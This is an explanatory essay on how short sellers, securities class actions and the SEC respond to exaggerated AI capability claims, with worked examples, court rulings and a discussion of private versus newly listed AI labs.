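In January 2025 Nathan Anderson announced that he was closing Hindenburg Research, the firm behind the reports on Nikola, iLearningEngines and Super Micro. The year before, India's market regulator had accused Hindenburg of breaking its rules over a report on the Adani conglomerate. Anderson wrote in his closing letter that no particular threat had prompted the decision, and that the work had been so intense that he had missed much of the rest of his life. Hindenburg's team of 11 had produced the best-known investigations of the period, and exposure of that quality depends on the very few people who are willing to do the work. The models of Miller and of Shleifer and Vishny do not include this limit.

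Michael Burry, who became famous for predicting the American housing collapse of 2008, shows how the other constraints affect an investor with a strong record. A regulatory filing in November 2025 showed that his fund held puts on 5 million Palantir shares and 1 million Nvidia shares at the end of September. Burry said the Palantir options cost him $9.2 million. The $912 million reported in the press was the value of the underlying shares. The options gave him the right to sell at $50 in 2027. Palantir was trading at about $182 at the end of September, so its price would have to fall by more than 70% for the options to be worth anything at expiry.

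By then Burry was already returning his clients' money. He had told them in October that his view of what shares were worth had differed from the market's for some time. He moved to writing a newsletter, where he argued that big technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. A company that spends $60 billion on chips and assumes they last six years records a cost of $10 billion a year. If they last three, the true cost is $20 billion a year, and the company overstates its annual profit by $10 billion until someone corrects the assumption.

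Nvidia's shares then followed much the same path as those in the example. They stood at about $187 when Burry's fund held its puts, rose 26% to a peak of $235.74 in May 2026, and were at $165.83 on the afternoon of November 23. Someone who sold the shares short at $187 and kept the position open would have been about 11% ahead after 14 months, before fees.

Burry used options and kept adjusting his positions. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Sells Nvidia Puts Days After Opening a Long Position* (2026) reported in September that he had sold his Nvidia puts expiring in December, because options lose value as they near expiry. Nvidia began its steepest fall about seven weeks later. He still profited from other positions, and by November 20 had taken gains on half the Nvidia puts he then held. On November 12 he doubled his bet against the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq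 exchange. According to The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry* (2026), he had closed that bet entirely by November 25. A quarter of his assets were in cash, and apart from puts on Palantir and one other company, almost all his positions would gain from rising prices. He was still pessimistic about Nvidia in the long run and planned to short it again near $200.

A trader who doubles a bet and drops it within two weeks may make a good profit, but his effect on the share price is an unclear signal of whether AI companies' claims are true.

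### Who profited in autumn 2026?

Hillerberg estimated that Nvidia's short sellers made $14.7 billion in the ten trading days to November 10. They were short about 304 million shares, and the price fell by $49, from $217.94 to $168.89. This was the largest short-selling gain on any American share in at least ten years.

Short sellers do not seem to have anticipated the fall in Nvidia's share price. The number of shares sold short dropped from 313 million to 304 million in the days before the first news reports about Huang, on October 29, and then barely moved until November 10, when short sellers bought back about 26 million. Only about 1.2% of the float was short, which is low even for Nvidia, and many of those positions were probably hedges against other bets. The price fell because of the scandal and a general retreat from AI shares. On the worst day of that retreat, November 5, short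 sellers made $5.7 billion.

Short sellers can profit from investors' mistakes as easily as from exposing exaggerated claims. Their best single day on Nvidia is still January 27, 2025, when they made $6.7 billion because investors misread DeepSeek's R1 as bad news for chip demand.

Hedge funds as a group had been net buyers of AI shares. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates* reported that within five trading days they sold as much in AI shares as their net purchases since the start of 2025. Some had turned earlier, and Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds increase short bets against Big Tech* described growing bearish positions during October. Hedge funds also held technology stocks during the dot-com boom rather than betting against them. A manager who expects prices to keep rising for a year has little reason to act on a suspicion that they are too high, and clients would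 punish one who did.

Buying was also risky. *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?* (Thoelcke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg journalist who had covered hedge funds for 16 years and had never seen a day like one in that first week of November.

### Small exaggerations by growing companies

A company that exaggerates somewhat while its business booms is a particularly bad target for short sellers. Suppose its shares trade at $100 but would be worth $90 without an inflated capability claim. The business then does better than investors expected, and the shares' true value rises 40% over the next year, to $126. A short seller who sold at $100 and exposes the exaggeration at the end of that year brings the price down only to $126 and loses $26 a share. The short seller would have made money only by exposing it within about four months.

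The danger to short sellers is growth that surprises investors, as Nvidia's did after DeepSeek released R1. Growth that investors already expect doesn't hurt short sellers, because the price includes it from the start.

A trader can offset some of this by buying shares in similar companies while selling the exaggerator short. If the rivals also gain 40%, $100 invested in them earns $40, the short loses $26, and the trader keeps $14 before costs. But if the exaggerating company grows about 11% more than its rivals, the profit disappears. A well-matched rival is hard to find because leading AI developers overtake one another every few months and, until recently, most had no listed shares.

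Short sellers earn far more from exposing outright fraud than from exposing exaggeration. The $7.1 million position from the earlier calculation would gain about $3.8 million if the shares fell 53%, as iLearningEngines' shares did by the close on the day Hindenburg published its report. It would gain $710,000 from a 10% correction, barely more than the cost of the research. An investigator with a small staff and a choice of targets will check whether a company's customers exist before checking whether its product is a little worse than claimed.

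## When can investors sue over an AI claim, and how do the cases end?

Class-action lawyers avoid the short seller's problem of being right too early because they sue after a share has fallen. They look for earlier statements that the bad news seems to contradict. Their fee usually comes out of what investors recover, so they too prefer cases with large losses to cases about small exaggerations. But they have to persuade a judge, and judges have dismissed many legal claims about AI before anyone examined the technology.

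Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5. *In re BofI Holding, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2020), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lists six things that investors must show. They must show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement or left out something material, and that it did so with scienter, meaning that it intended to deceive or was deliberately reckless. They must also show that the statement was connected with buying or selling a security, that they relied on it, that they lost money, and that the falsehood caused the loss.

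The judge's ruling on the company's request to dismiss the case often decides the outcome. The judge assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to fraud. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 makes this stage harder for investors than in an ordinary lawsuit. They must explain why each statement was misleading when the company made it, and they normally can't demand internal documents until the judge has ruled. This makes AI claims harder to challenge, because the best evidence, such as failed test runs or logs of how often staff intervened, is usually inside the company.

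### What counts as a false AI claim

Investors have had some success suing companies that allegedly credited AI with work done by people. GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods such as furniture, told investors that its technology used "complex AI software". Employees told the investors' lawyers that the company relied on manual calculations and needed 100 IT staff to keep the system running. The judge largely credited these accounts and let the claim proceed, according to Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025), an analysis by lawyers at a firm that usually defends companies.

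Investors sued General Motors over statements about Cruise, its self-driving car subsidiary. Cruise's chief executive had said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". The judge let the claim over that statement proceed because an investor could reasonably take it to mean no human input at all, and the company did not dispute that people helped to operate the cars. Claims over "fully driverless" and "fully autonomous" failed because GM and Cruise had consistently explained that the words meant only that no safety driver sat in the car, and had disclosed the remote operators. A company can therefore use a strong word if it defines it publicly and sticks to the definition. This protects investors who read the filings better than those who see only the headline.

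Lawsuits over claims about how well a system works have done worse. Investors argued that Tesla had exaggerated its cars' ability to drive with no human intervention. The judge dismissed the claim because the investors offered no specific facts from the time showing that the cars could not complete the drives Tesla described. One witness said that the Autopilot department "absolutely" knew the statements were exaggerations, but the judge found this too vague. In the GM case, a claim over the phrase "safer than a human driver" failed because the investors described cars driving erratically without addressing whether human drivers do the same.

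The reasoning in the GM case would probably extend to benchmark scores. An investor who alleged that a coding model was worse than its developer said would need results for the model and for whatever the developer compared it with, on the same task at about the same time. Independent testers publish such results for public models, so this investor might be better placed than Tesla's investors were. The developer could still argue that its own test used a different setup.

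### Puffery, opinions and forecasts

A false statement gives investors a case only if it is material. Courts treat general praise such as "world-class AI" as puffery because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In the BofI case, which concerned a savings bank, the trial judge dropped many of the bank's statements but kept its assurance that it had "not loosened credit quality" to make more loans, which someone could check against the loans. By the same reasoning, a court would probably treat "our AI transforms customer service" as puffery, but not "our AI resolves 70% of requests without a person."

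Statements of opinion get more protection than statements of fact. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue if the speaker did not hold the opinion, if the sentence contains a false fact, or if the speaker left out facts about the opinion's basis and the omission makes it misleading. The case concerned a share offering, but lower courts have widely applied it to Rule 10b-5. If a chief executive says, "We believe our system reads scans as accurately as a doctor," but the company never ran a comparison, investors could argue that the sentence misled them about the basis for the belief. If the company ran ten comparisons and one came out badly, they would probably lose.

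The safe harbor in the 1995 act protects forecasts. A company is not liable in a private suit for a forecast that it labels as one and accompanies with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must show that the speaker knew the forecast was false, so recklessness is not enough. The safe harbor does not cover statements about the present or forecasts in an initial public offering. A judge dismissed a claim against Vicor, which makes electronic components for AI hardware, partly because the company had described a deal with a large customer as something it expected and not as a firm agreement.

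The suit against Apple depends on whether its claims about Siri, its voice assistant, were forecasts or statements of present fact. In June 2024 Apple previewed a version of Siri that would use personal information and understand what was on the screen. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026) reports that the features were supposed to arrive with that year's iPhone software, and that Apple was still working on them in February 2026. A promise to release something in the autumn is a forecast. But the investors also allege that Apple barely had a working prototype and showed video mock-ups of technology that did not exist, according to *Apple, Inc*, a case summary by their law firm, Kessler Topaz. A video of a feature at work implies that the feature already works, as Nikola's video did for its truck, and the safe harbor would not protect that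 claim.

Warnings can also mislead if they describe a problem as possible when it has already happened. Shah, Riper and Nasta describe a suit against The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*. The company's managers allegedly kept warning about AI risks in general terms while customers were already having trouble moving to its new AI platform.

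In May 2026 a federal appeals court in New York narrowed this argument in a case against the clothing retailer Gap. According to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), the judges held that when a company warns about a risk found throughout its industry, it does not imply that it has not yet experienced the problem. An AI company that warns its models make mistakes could probably rely on this ruling, because all models make them. A company that warned a particular launch might be delayed, when its managers knew it already had been, would have a weaker defence.

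### Proving intent

Investors must also allege facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or deliberate recklessness. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, that inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. An innocent explanation is often easy to find in AI cases, because engineers may honestly have expected to fix a problem in time. Apple argues there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the two Siri features would take longer than expected, as Reuters' *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026) reports.

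Courts do not automatically treat executives as knowing what their employees know. In the BofI case, the trial judge found the allegations of intent strong enough against only the chief executive among the five executives, which was enough to keep the company in the case as well. At an AI developer, engineers might know that a demonstration worked one time in ten, while the executive who presented it has seen only the successful recording.

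Wanting a higher share price is not enough to prove intent, since nearly every executive wants one. Courts look for more specific evidence, such as unusually large or well-timed share sales. Li found that AI talk rose most where chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price. This shows a real incentive, but it would not prove intent in any one case.

### Reliance and loss

Few investors could prove they had read a particular press release, so courts let them presume reliance. The theory is that the price in an efficient market reflects all public information, including false statements, so anyone who bought at that price relied on those statements indirectly. Li's evidence that shares rise within three days of AI talk fits this theory well. Investors in private companies generally cannot use the presumption because it requires an efficient public market.

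It is harder to show that the falsehood caused a loss. Suppose a false AI claim adds $10 to a share's price, and an investor buys at $50. If the investor sells at $50 while the claim still stands, the investor loses nothing, because the next buyer has paid the same extra $10. If the truth comes out and the price drops by $15 to $35, with $10 of the drop due to the news and $5 to a general fall in AI shares, the investor can claim only the $10. The 1995 act also caps damages at the purchase price minus the average price over the 90 days after the news. If the shares recover and average $46 over those 90 days, the cap is $4.

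To show that the truth came out, investors usually identify a corrective disclosure. The Ninth Circuit is fairly generous about what counts. The news can come from a whistleblower, an analyst or a reporter as well as from the company, it can emerge in stages, and it need not match the original statement point by point. But there must be some news. Li found that investors lost money gradually after companies talked about AI, and such investors may have no disclosure to point to.

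A suit that survives dismissal can still fail when the investors ask the judge to let them sue as a group. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, reversed an order that had let Boeing investors do so, because they had not explained how they would calculate how much the alleged falsehoods had inflated the share price on any given day. AI suits could easily have the same problem. If a company honestly promised a feature in June and learned in October that it would be late, the price became fraudulently inflated only in October, and the investors' expert would have to separate the two periods.

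### When a short report counts

Two appeals courts have been sceptical that a short seller's report counts as a corrective disclosure, even though it accuses the company of exaggerating and the share price often falls the same day.

The BofI investors relied on eight posts that anonymous short sellers had published on Seeking Alpha. The shares fell each time, but the trial judge held that the posts could not have revealed anything because they drew only on public information. The appeals judges also rejected the posts, but because they found it implausible that investors had taken them as proof that BofI's statements were false, given that the writers were anonymous and stood to gain if others sold (Mayer Brown, *Reversing Dismissal of Securities Class Action*, 2020). The law firm Skadden (2020) notes that the appeals court refused to rule out every disclosure based on public information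 and asked in each case whether the investors' theory was plausible.

The court did accept another source, a lawsuit that former BofI auditor Charles Erhart filed against the bank in October 2015. He alleged, among other things, that BofI had doctored reports to its regulator. The shares fell 30.2% by the close of trading the next day. The court held that the suit could count as a corrective disclosure even though nobody had later confirmed the allegations. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented on this point because he wanted outside confirmation.

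A month later, in *Grigsby v. BofI Holding, Inc* (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected another article by an anonymous short seller, who had no special expertise and had used only public sources. But it also held that material obtained through a freedom-of-information request is not public until the requester discloses it. Short sellers who file such requests may therefore produce evidence that a court will treat as new.

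The Fourth Circuit case concerned IonQ, a quantum computer maker whose claims resemble those of an AI developer. In October 2020 IonQ announced a 32-qubit machine that would have been the most powerful quantum computer available (a qubit is its basic unit of information). In May 2022 the short seller Scorpion Capital attacked the company, using public information and interviews with unnamed former employees, customers and experts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). The shares fell about 45% in nine days (Morrison Foerster, *Securities Fraud Claims Based on Short Reports*). Investors sued over the technology and also alleged that IonQ had concealed that a third party was behind its growing orders, according to *Deciding Issue of First Impression* (2025) by Cooley, IonQ's lawyers.

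In *Defeo v. IonQ, Inc* (2025), the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. Paul Weiss' *Fourth Circuit Holds That Securities Fraud Case Based on Short Seller Report* quotes the court's view that the anonymous sources and disclaimers in short seller Scorpion's report made its "evidentiary value evaporate". The court was especially troubled by a disclaimer about tailoring quotations. It also held that IonQ's press release about the report was not a corrective disclosure. The court was deciding whether the report could support a lawsuit, not whether IonQ's machine worked as advertised.

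Together, the rulings make it hard for investors to base a lawsuit on a short seller's report. A court may find that a report based on public records revealed nothing new, or that one based on insiders, who usually want to stay anonymous, is unreliable. A report is more likely to support a suit if a named author publishes original documents, as Hindenburg did with text messages and photographs from Nikola. Disclaimers add to the difficulty, because the IonQ judges counted warnings about accuracy against the report, while Left's conviction gives short sellers a reason to warn readers more fully about their trading.

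A report that fails this test can still give lawyers a lead. They can interview former employees themselves, put those accounts in the complaint, and rely on a later event, such as a restatement, to show that the truth became public.

### How many suits, and how large

Cornerstone Research counted 7 AI-related class actions by investors in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Those last 15 made up 13% of core filings, which exclude merger suits.

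Other researchers get different totals because they define "AI-related" differently. For 2021 to 2025, Cornerstone Research counted 52 cases, while *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, found 80 by searching complaints for AI terms. Up to March 2026, CRA found 87 cases, of which only 37 (43%) alleged AI washing, while 67 concerned demand for AI products or the company's ability to make money from them. Shah and colleagues kept only cases with allegations specifically about AI, and found AI washing in 33 of 51 (65%). A case in the wider group may have little to do with a model's capabilities. For example, investors in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, allege that it understated the risk of depending on a single data centre supplier.

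The 15 suits from early 2026 made up 73% of the losses that Cornerstone Research measured. Its measure compares a company's market value on the trading day before the class period ends with its value on the trading day after. If a company has a billion shares and the price falls from $60 to $54 when bad news breaks, the measured loss is $6 billion. If the whole market dropped 4% over the same days, about $2.4 billion of that loss had nothing to do with the news. The figure also includes shares bought before the false statement, whose buyers have no claim. A second measure starts from the highest value during the class period, so the loss would be $46 billion if the shares had peaked at $100.

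Three of the AI suits accounted for roughly $374 billion of the $385 billion in AI-related losses, leaving about $11 billion for the other 12. Cornerstone Research quotes Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, on how much a few cases can shape such trends. The 73% figure mainly reflects sharp share-price falls at a few giant companies and is not evidence that AI companies exaggerate more than others.

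### How the cases end

Law360's analysis covered all nine decisions on motions to dismiss in AI cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025. In each one, the judge dismissed the case in whole or in part. The nine include the GigaCloud and GM cases, in which an important AI claim survived. The analysis concluded that AI suits were no more likely than others to survive.

Lawyers who represent investors disagree. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026), three of them wrote that AI suits settle more often than other securities suits and that judges dismiss them less often, but they gave no rates. Both groups have clients to reassure, and nine rulings are too few to settle the matter, since a dismissal rate of 50% in a sample that small would have a margin of error of about 33 percentage points.

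Settlements are just as scarce. Shah and colleagues found eight by the end of January 2026, with a median of about $4.1 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions in general. The eight ranged from $1.3 million, from the online seller Aterian, to $189 million, from TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks. TuSimple's settlement made up about 72% of the total, and without it the average falls from $33 million to about $10.7 million.

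Timing probably skews these results toward dismissals. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that securities suits settling in 2026 took a median of 3.7 years, while dismissals took about 1.5 years. More than half the AI suits filed since 2020 date from 2024 or later, so many of the dismissals have already happened, while most of the settlements are probably still to come. Across all kinds of securities suits in the first half of 2026, the paper cites one firm's count of 56 dismissals and another's of 39 settlements, with a median payment of $20 million.

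An investor lawsuit against C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, has narrowed to a dispute over one sentence. Investors sued in March 2022 over several statements, including some about the company's access to the sales force of Baker Hughes, an energy technology company. Four years later, a judge permanently dismissed every Rule 10b-5 claim, according to C3.ai's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Investors can still challenge one sentence in the document for the company's 2020 share offering, under a different law that does not require proof of intent. That sentence is about how much revenue C3.ai recognized from Baker Hughes, so the court's decision will not show whether the software worked.

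Innodata's investors alleged that the company had renamed its business several times and most recently called itself an AI company, when it actually supplied human labour to AI developers. The allegation resembles the one against GigaCloud, but a New Jersey judge dismissed the case in April 2026. According to Mealey's *Judge* (2026), a legal news report, the investors had not alleged enough about falsity, intent or the cause of their loss. The judge left them free to try again.

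Investors sued Upstart in 2022 over a lending model that the company described as fully automated. They allege that the model could not cope with rising interest rates, and that Upstart had to intervene manually and fund loans itself. The company lost about 95% of its $30.3 billion peak market value during the class period. A judge in Ohio let some claims proceed in 2023, and the investors filed an amended complaint in September 2025.

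The Apple case may be the most important one still open. Apple announced in March 2025 that it was delaying the Siri features, so the plaintiff, South Korea's National Pension Service, does not need a short seller to show that the truth came out. Morgan Stanley then lowered its rating of the shares, citing a survey that suggested fewer people would upgrade their phones. But the suit also accuses Apple of misleading investors about whether it had obeyed a court order on its App Store, and news about the two subjects overlapped. If the case survives, the investors will have to work out how much of the fall in Apple's share price came from each.

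| Company | Disputed AI or technology claim | Latest ruling or step |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Cars can drive with no human intervention | Dismissed, September 2024 |
| GigaCloud | Uses complex AI software | Claim survived, January 2025 |
| General Motors (Cruise) | Human "out of the loop" | Claim survived, March 2025 |
| IonQ | Power of its quantum computer | Dismissal upheld, April 2025 |
| Vicor | Expected deal with a large customer | Dismissed, June 2025 |
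| Upstart | Automated lending model | Amended complaint, September 2025 |
| C3.ai (2022 suit) | Partnership with Baker Hughes | Rule 10b-5 claims dismissed, March 2026 |
| Innodata | AI expertise | Dismissed with leave to refile, April 2026 |
| Oddity (beauty products) | AI that short sellers called a basic questionnaire | Awaiting ruling on dismissal, May 2026 |
| Apple | New Siri features | Awaiting ruling on dismissal, May 2026 |

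A court also dismissed a second suit against C3.ai in full in July 2026, less than a year after investors filed it, according to edgar.tools' *C3.ai securities class action complaint dismissed in full* (2026). But a dismissal does not show that a company's statements were true. Prosecutors charged iLearningEngines executives with fraud after a judge had permanently dismissed an investor suit against the company.

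### What the SEC has done

The SEC can pursue the same statements without showing that anyone relied on them or lost money, and for some violations it needs to prove only negligence. It brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers. Delphia had falsely said that it used its clients' data to help an AI system pick investments, and Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia settled for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

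The first such case against a listed company came in January 2025. Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the speech recognition in the first version. Presto later said that its own version removed the need for human order-taking, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The company settled and paid no fine.

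These are modest results for an agency with such broad powers. In February 2025 the SEC created a unit for cyber and emerging technologies, whose work includes fraud involving AI. Two months later the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private shopping app. But Shah and colleagues counted only a couple of high-profile SEC cases over AI claims by 2025. They also noted that the AI task force the SEC announced that August was meant to help the agency use AI in its own work. SEC staff have also written to companies warning them not to describe their AI as more autonomous, scalable or mature than it is. Such letters take little effort and can arrive before investors lose money, but they carry no penalty.

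The agency has also made it easier for companies to avoid private suits. In September 2025 it said it would no longer delay a company's share offering because the company requires investors to arbitrate their claims, which usually prevents them from suing as a group.

### Who pays

Companies buy liability insurance for their directors and officers, and insurers pay most of the typical settlement. The policies usually exclude fraud only after a court has established it in a final ruling. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle before a verdict, since a finding of fraud could leave investors trying to collect from uninsured defendants.

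The company pays any part of a settlement that its insurance doesn't cover, and that cost falls on its current shareholders. Suppose the insurer pays $15 million of a $20 million settlement and the company pays $5 million. An investor who bought at the inflated price and still holds the shares receives some of the settlement but, as a part-owner, also bears some of the $5 million. Someone who bought after the truth came out bears part of that cost and receives nothing. People who sold at the inflated price keep their gain, and the executive who made the claim usually contributes nothing.

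Individuals occasionally face personal liability. In March 2026 a jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading investors about the number of fake accounts on Twitter. The case was one of three securities class actions to reach a verdict in the first half of the year, and no other year since 2009 had more than one such verdict.

Investors usually recover little of what they lose. In Rule 10b-5 cases that settled in the first half of 2026, the median payment was 5.4% of investors' estimated losses, before lawyers' fees.

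When a company's exaggeration comes to light, the fall in its share price usually costs shareholders far more than the lawsuit does. Among companies that investors sued in the first half of 2026, the median fall in market value at the end of the class period was $581 million. The median settlement in those six months was $20 million, about 3% as much. The two figures come from different groups of companies, and part of any fall has other causes.

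## What changes when an AI lab is private, or has only just listed?

A company's share price can fall, and a class action can follow, only if the public can trade its shares. Until 2026, most of the companies that build leading AI models had no publicly traded shares. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June that year, and Anthropic followed on November 19. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was also expected to list in 2026 but now plans to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

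| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | What else the shares cover |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Listed, as Alphabet | Search, advertising, cloud computing |
| Meta | Listed | Social networks and their advertising |
| xAI | Listed since June, as part of SpaceX | Rockets and satellite internet |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 19 | Very little |
| Zhipu AI, MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | Very little |
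| OpenAI | Private | – |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to bet against a claim. Suppose a developer makes up a tenth of its parent company's value, and an exaggerated claim inflates the developer's value by 20%. The parent's shares are then overpriced by about 2%, no more than they might move on an ordinary day. A trader who thinks xAI has oversold its models also has to bet against its parent's rocket and satellite businesses. Only Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax, among the developers in the table, have a share price that depends mainly on how good people think their models are.

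### What private ownership removes

When an AI lab is private, short sellers have no shares to bet against, there is no daily share price, and most class actions aren't possible. Its accounts also aren't public, even if an auditor has checked them.

Rule 10b-5 still applies to private labs, and private investors can ask for information that stock-market traders don't see, such as customer contracts or internal usage data. Two fraud cases against founders of small AI companies show how well these protections work.

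Nate's shopping app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website, and its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud, alleging that the software completed effectively none of the purchases itself and that contractors in the Philippines were entering the orders. An investor who tried the app would have learned little about how it worked, because the goods arrived either way. The news site The Information had reported on the human labour in 2022, and Nate ran out of money in early 2023, about two years before the charges.

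Joonko, a recruitment startup, claimed to use AI to find job candidates from underrepresented groups. The SEC and prosecutors charged its founder, Ilit Raz, in June 2024. The SEC alleged that she had raised at least $21 million with invented customers and testimonials, and that she gave a suspicious investor forged bank statements and contracts. In this case a private investor checked the company's claims but at first received false information.

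Nate allegedly lied about who did the work, and Joonko about who its customers were. Short sellers tend to investigate the same kinds of claims at listed companies, but nobody outside Nate or Joonko could profit from finding out. An investor who discovers a fraud at a private company can refuse to put in more money or go to court, but by then the original investment is usually lost.

The SEC's whistleblower programme, which pays people whose tips lead to large penalties, also covers private companies. Employees can speak publicly too. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. The warning produced a great deal of discussion, but Anthropic had no share price at the time, so there was no measurable financial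 penalty.

OpenAI responded in a way that reduced its exposure to the market. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that with "everything happening with safety" this was an "ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present concerns. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, with no sale in sight.

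### OpenAI's two revenue figures

OpenAI's investors presumably see its accounts. Everyone else relies on leaks, and in autumn 2026 the leaks differed by $20 billion. In September, press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure had been adjusted upward to count sales made through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Without that adjustment, it was about $50 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported a similar figure at the end of November and said it had barely changed in two months, while OpenAI described its revenue as "rapidly growing".

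An AI developer's reported revenue can depend on who counts as the seller. Say a business pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $30 and passes on $70. The developer can record $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, or $70 of revenue. Its profit is the same. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on whether the developer or the cloud company controls the service before the customer gets it, and a listed company has to explain its choice in audited accounts.

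The $70 billion figure may have been true. It was misleading mainly to anyone who compared it with OpenAI's earlier figures or with those of a rival that counts differently. In November, The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter. That fits the lower figure better, since four such quarters make $40 billion and revenue had been growing.

The choice of method makes a big difference to a valuation. In September, OpenAI was seeking at least $1.4 trillion, which is 20 times revenue of $70 billion but 28 times revenue of $50 billion. An investor who thought 20 times revenue was fair and used the lower figure would have offered $1 trillion. No outsider could have sued over the difference, because the number reached the public through unnamed sources and nobody had bought listed shares relying on it.

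EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has since lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, and the amount it wants to raise from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, because investors were less interested than it had expected. It had not completed even the smaller round by December 1. The lower valuation may reflect the wider market rather than discipline, because the target fell by 11% and an autumn sell-off had taken the main American share indexes down by more than 10%. The new target is still 47% above the company's last valuation as of June, which was $852 billion according to Fortune (2026).

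### Substitutes for a public price

Funding rounds produce the best-known figure for a private company's value, but they happen only once or twice a year. The figure leaves out the views of doubters, and it also tends to be too high because the investors' shares come with protection that ordinary shares lack. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a startup, which is then reported as a $1 billion valuation. The contract usually lets the investor take the $100 million back first if the company is sold cheaply. In a sale for $300 million, the investor would get $100 million instead of $30 million. Part of the original $100 million bought that protection, so the ordinary shares, which the founders and staff hold, are worth less than the reported valuation implies.

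In a tender offer, investors buy shares from employees at a single price agreed in advance. Employees know more than outside investors about whether the product works, so heavy selling would be informative. But employees also sell for personal reasons, such as buying a house, and the company usually decides who may take part and publishes little about the result. Private trading between existing and new shareholders gives a vaguer signal. In June, for example, Fortune mentioned hearsay that OpenAI's shares were in less demand than Anthropic's, rather than an actual price.

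Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, did a little better before Anthropic listed. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which was slow growth by its standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimated from these markets that the news lowered the company's expected value by about 4%. Mowshowitz thought the drop was small because people already knew that its models had been through a difficult period. Stock markets are supposed to respond this quickly and proportionately, but a few bettors with small stakes cannot fund an investigation.

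Traders can also bet on a private lab through listed companies that own part of it or supply it. SoftBank and Microsoft hold large stakes in OpenAI, while Oracle and CoreWeave rent computing power to AI developers. But the stakes are usually too small a part of the owner's value to be a useful way to bet on the lab. If a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a lab worth $1 trillion, a scandal that wipes 20% off the lab costs its owner $50 billion, or 1.7%. SoftBank is more exposed, and its shares fell 14.5% on November 20, their worst day in more than two years (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). But the whole Taiwanese market dropped 6.7% that day, and the news was about AI spending in general.

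The suppliers' share prices follow demand for chips more than the accuracy of any lab's claims. By the afternoon of November 23, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, CoreWeave had risen 21% and Oracle 12%, while Anthropic, which rents computing power, had fallen 4% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*). A trader who had shorted CoreWeave and Oracle to bet against Anthropic would have lost heavily, even though Anthropic's shares fell.

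Traders use these substitutes anyway. The venture capitalist Tunguz found that AI cloud companies had the highest short interest of any AI-related group, with a median of 16.8% of the float. Charles Schwab's *Short Interest Monitor* (2026) recorded one of the biggest jumps in short interest at CoreWeave in early June. Much of that pessimism concerns debt and how fast chips lose value, so it puts little pressure on OpenAI to be careful about what it says its models can do.

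### What a listing adds

When an AI lab lists, the public learns more about it. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC on June 1. Its notice that day gave no price or number of shares, and the public could read the full document only in late October, less than four weeks before trading began. It revealed much that had been secret or rumoured. Mowshowitz worked out from it that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, had generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. The document also showed that an apparent $80 billion loss arose because Anthropic had to revalue notes that convert into shares after its shares rose in value.

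Some readers suspected Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which the October filing left out. Mowshowitz disagreed, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, and he expected the figures in the next version. Readers can't examine OpenAI for similar omissions, because it has published no equivalent document.

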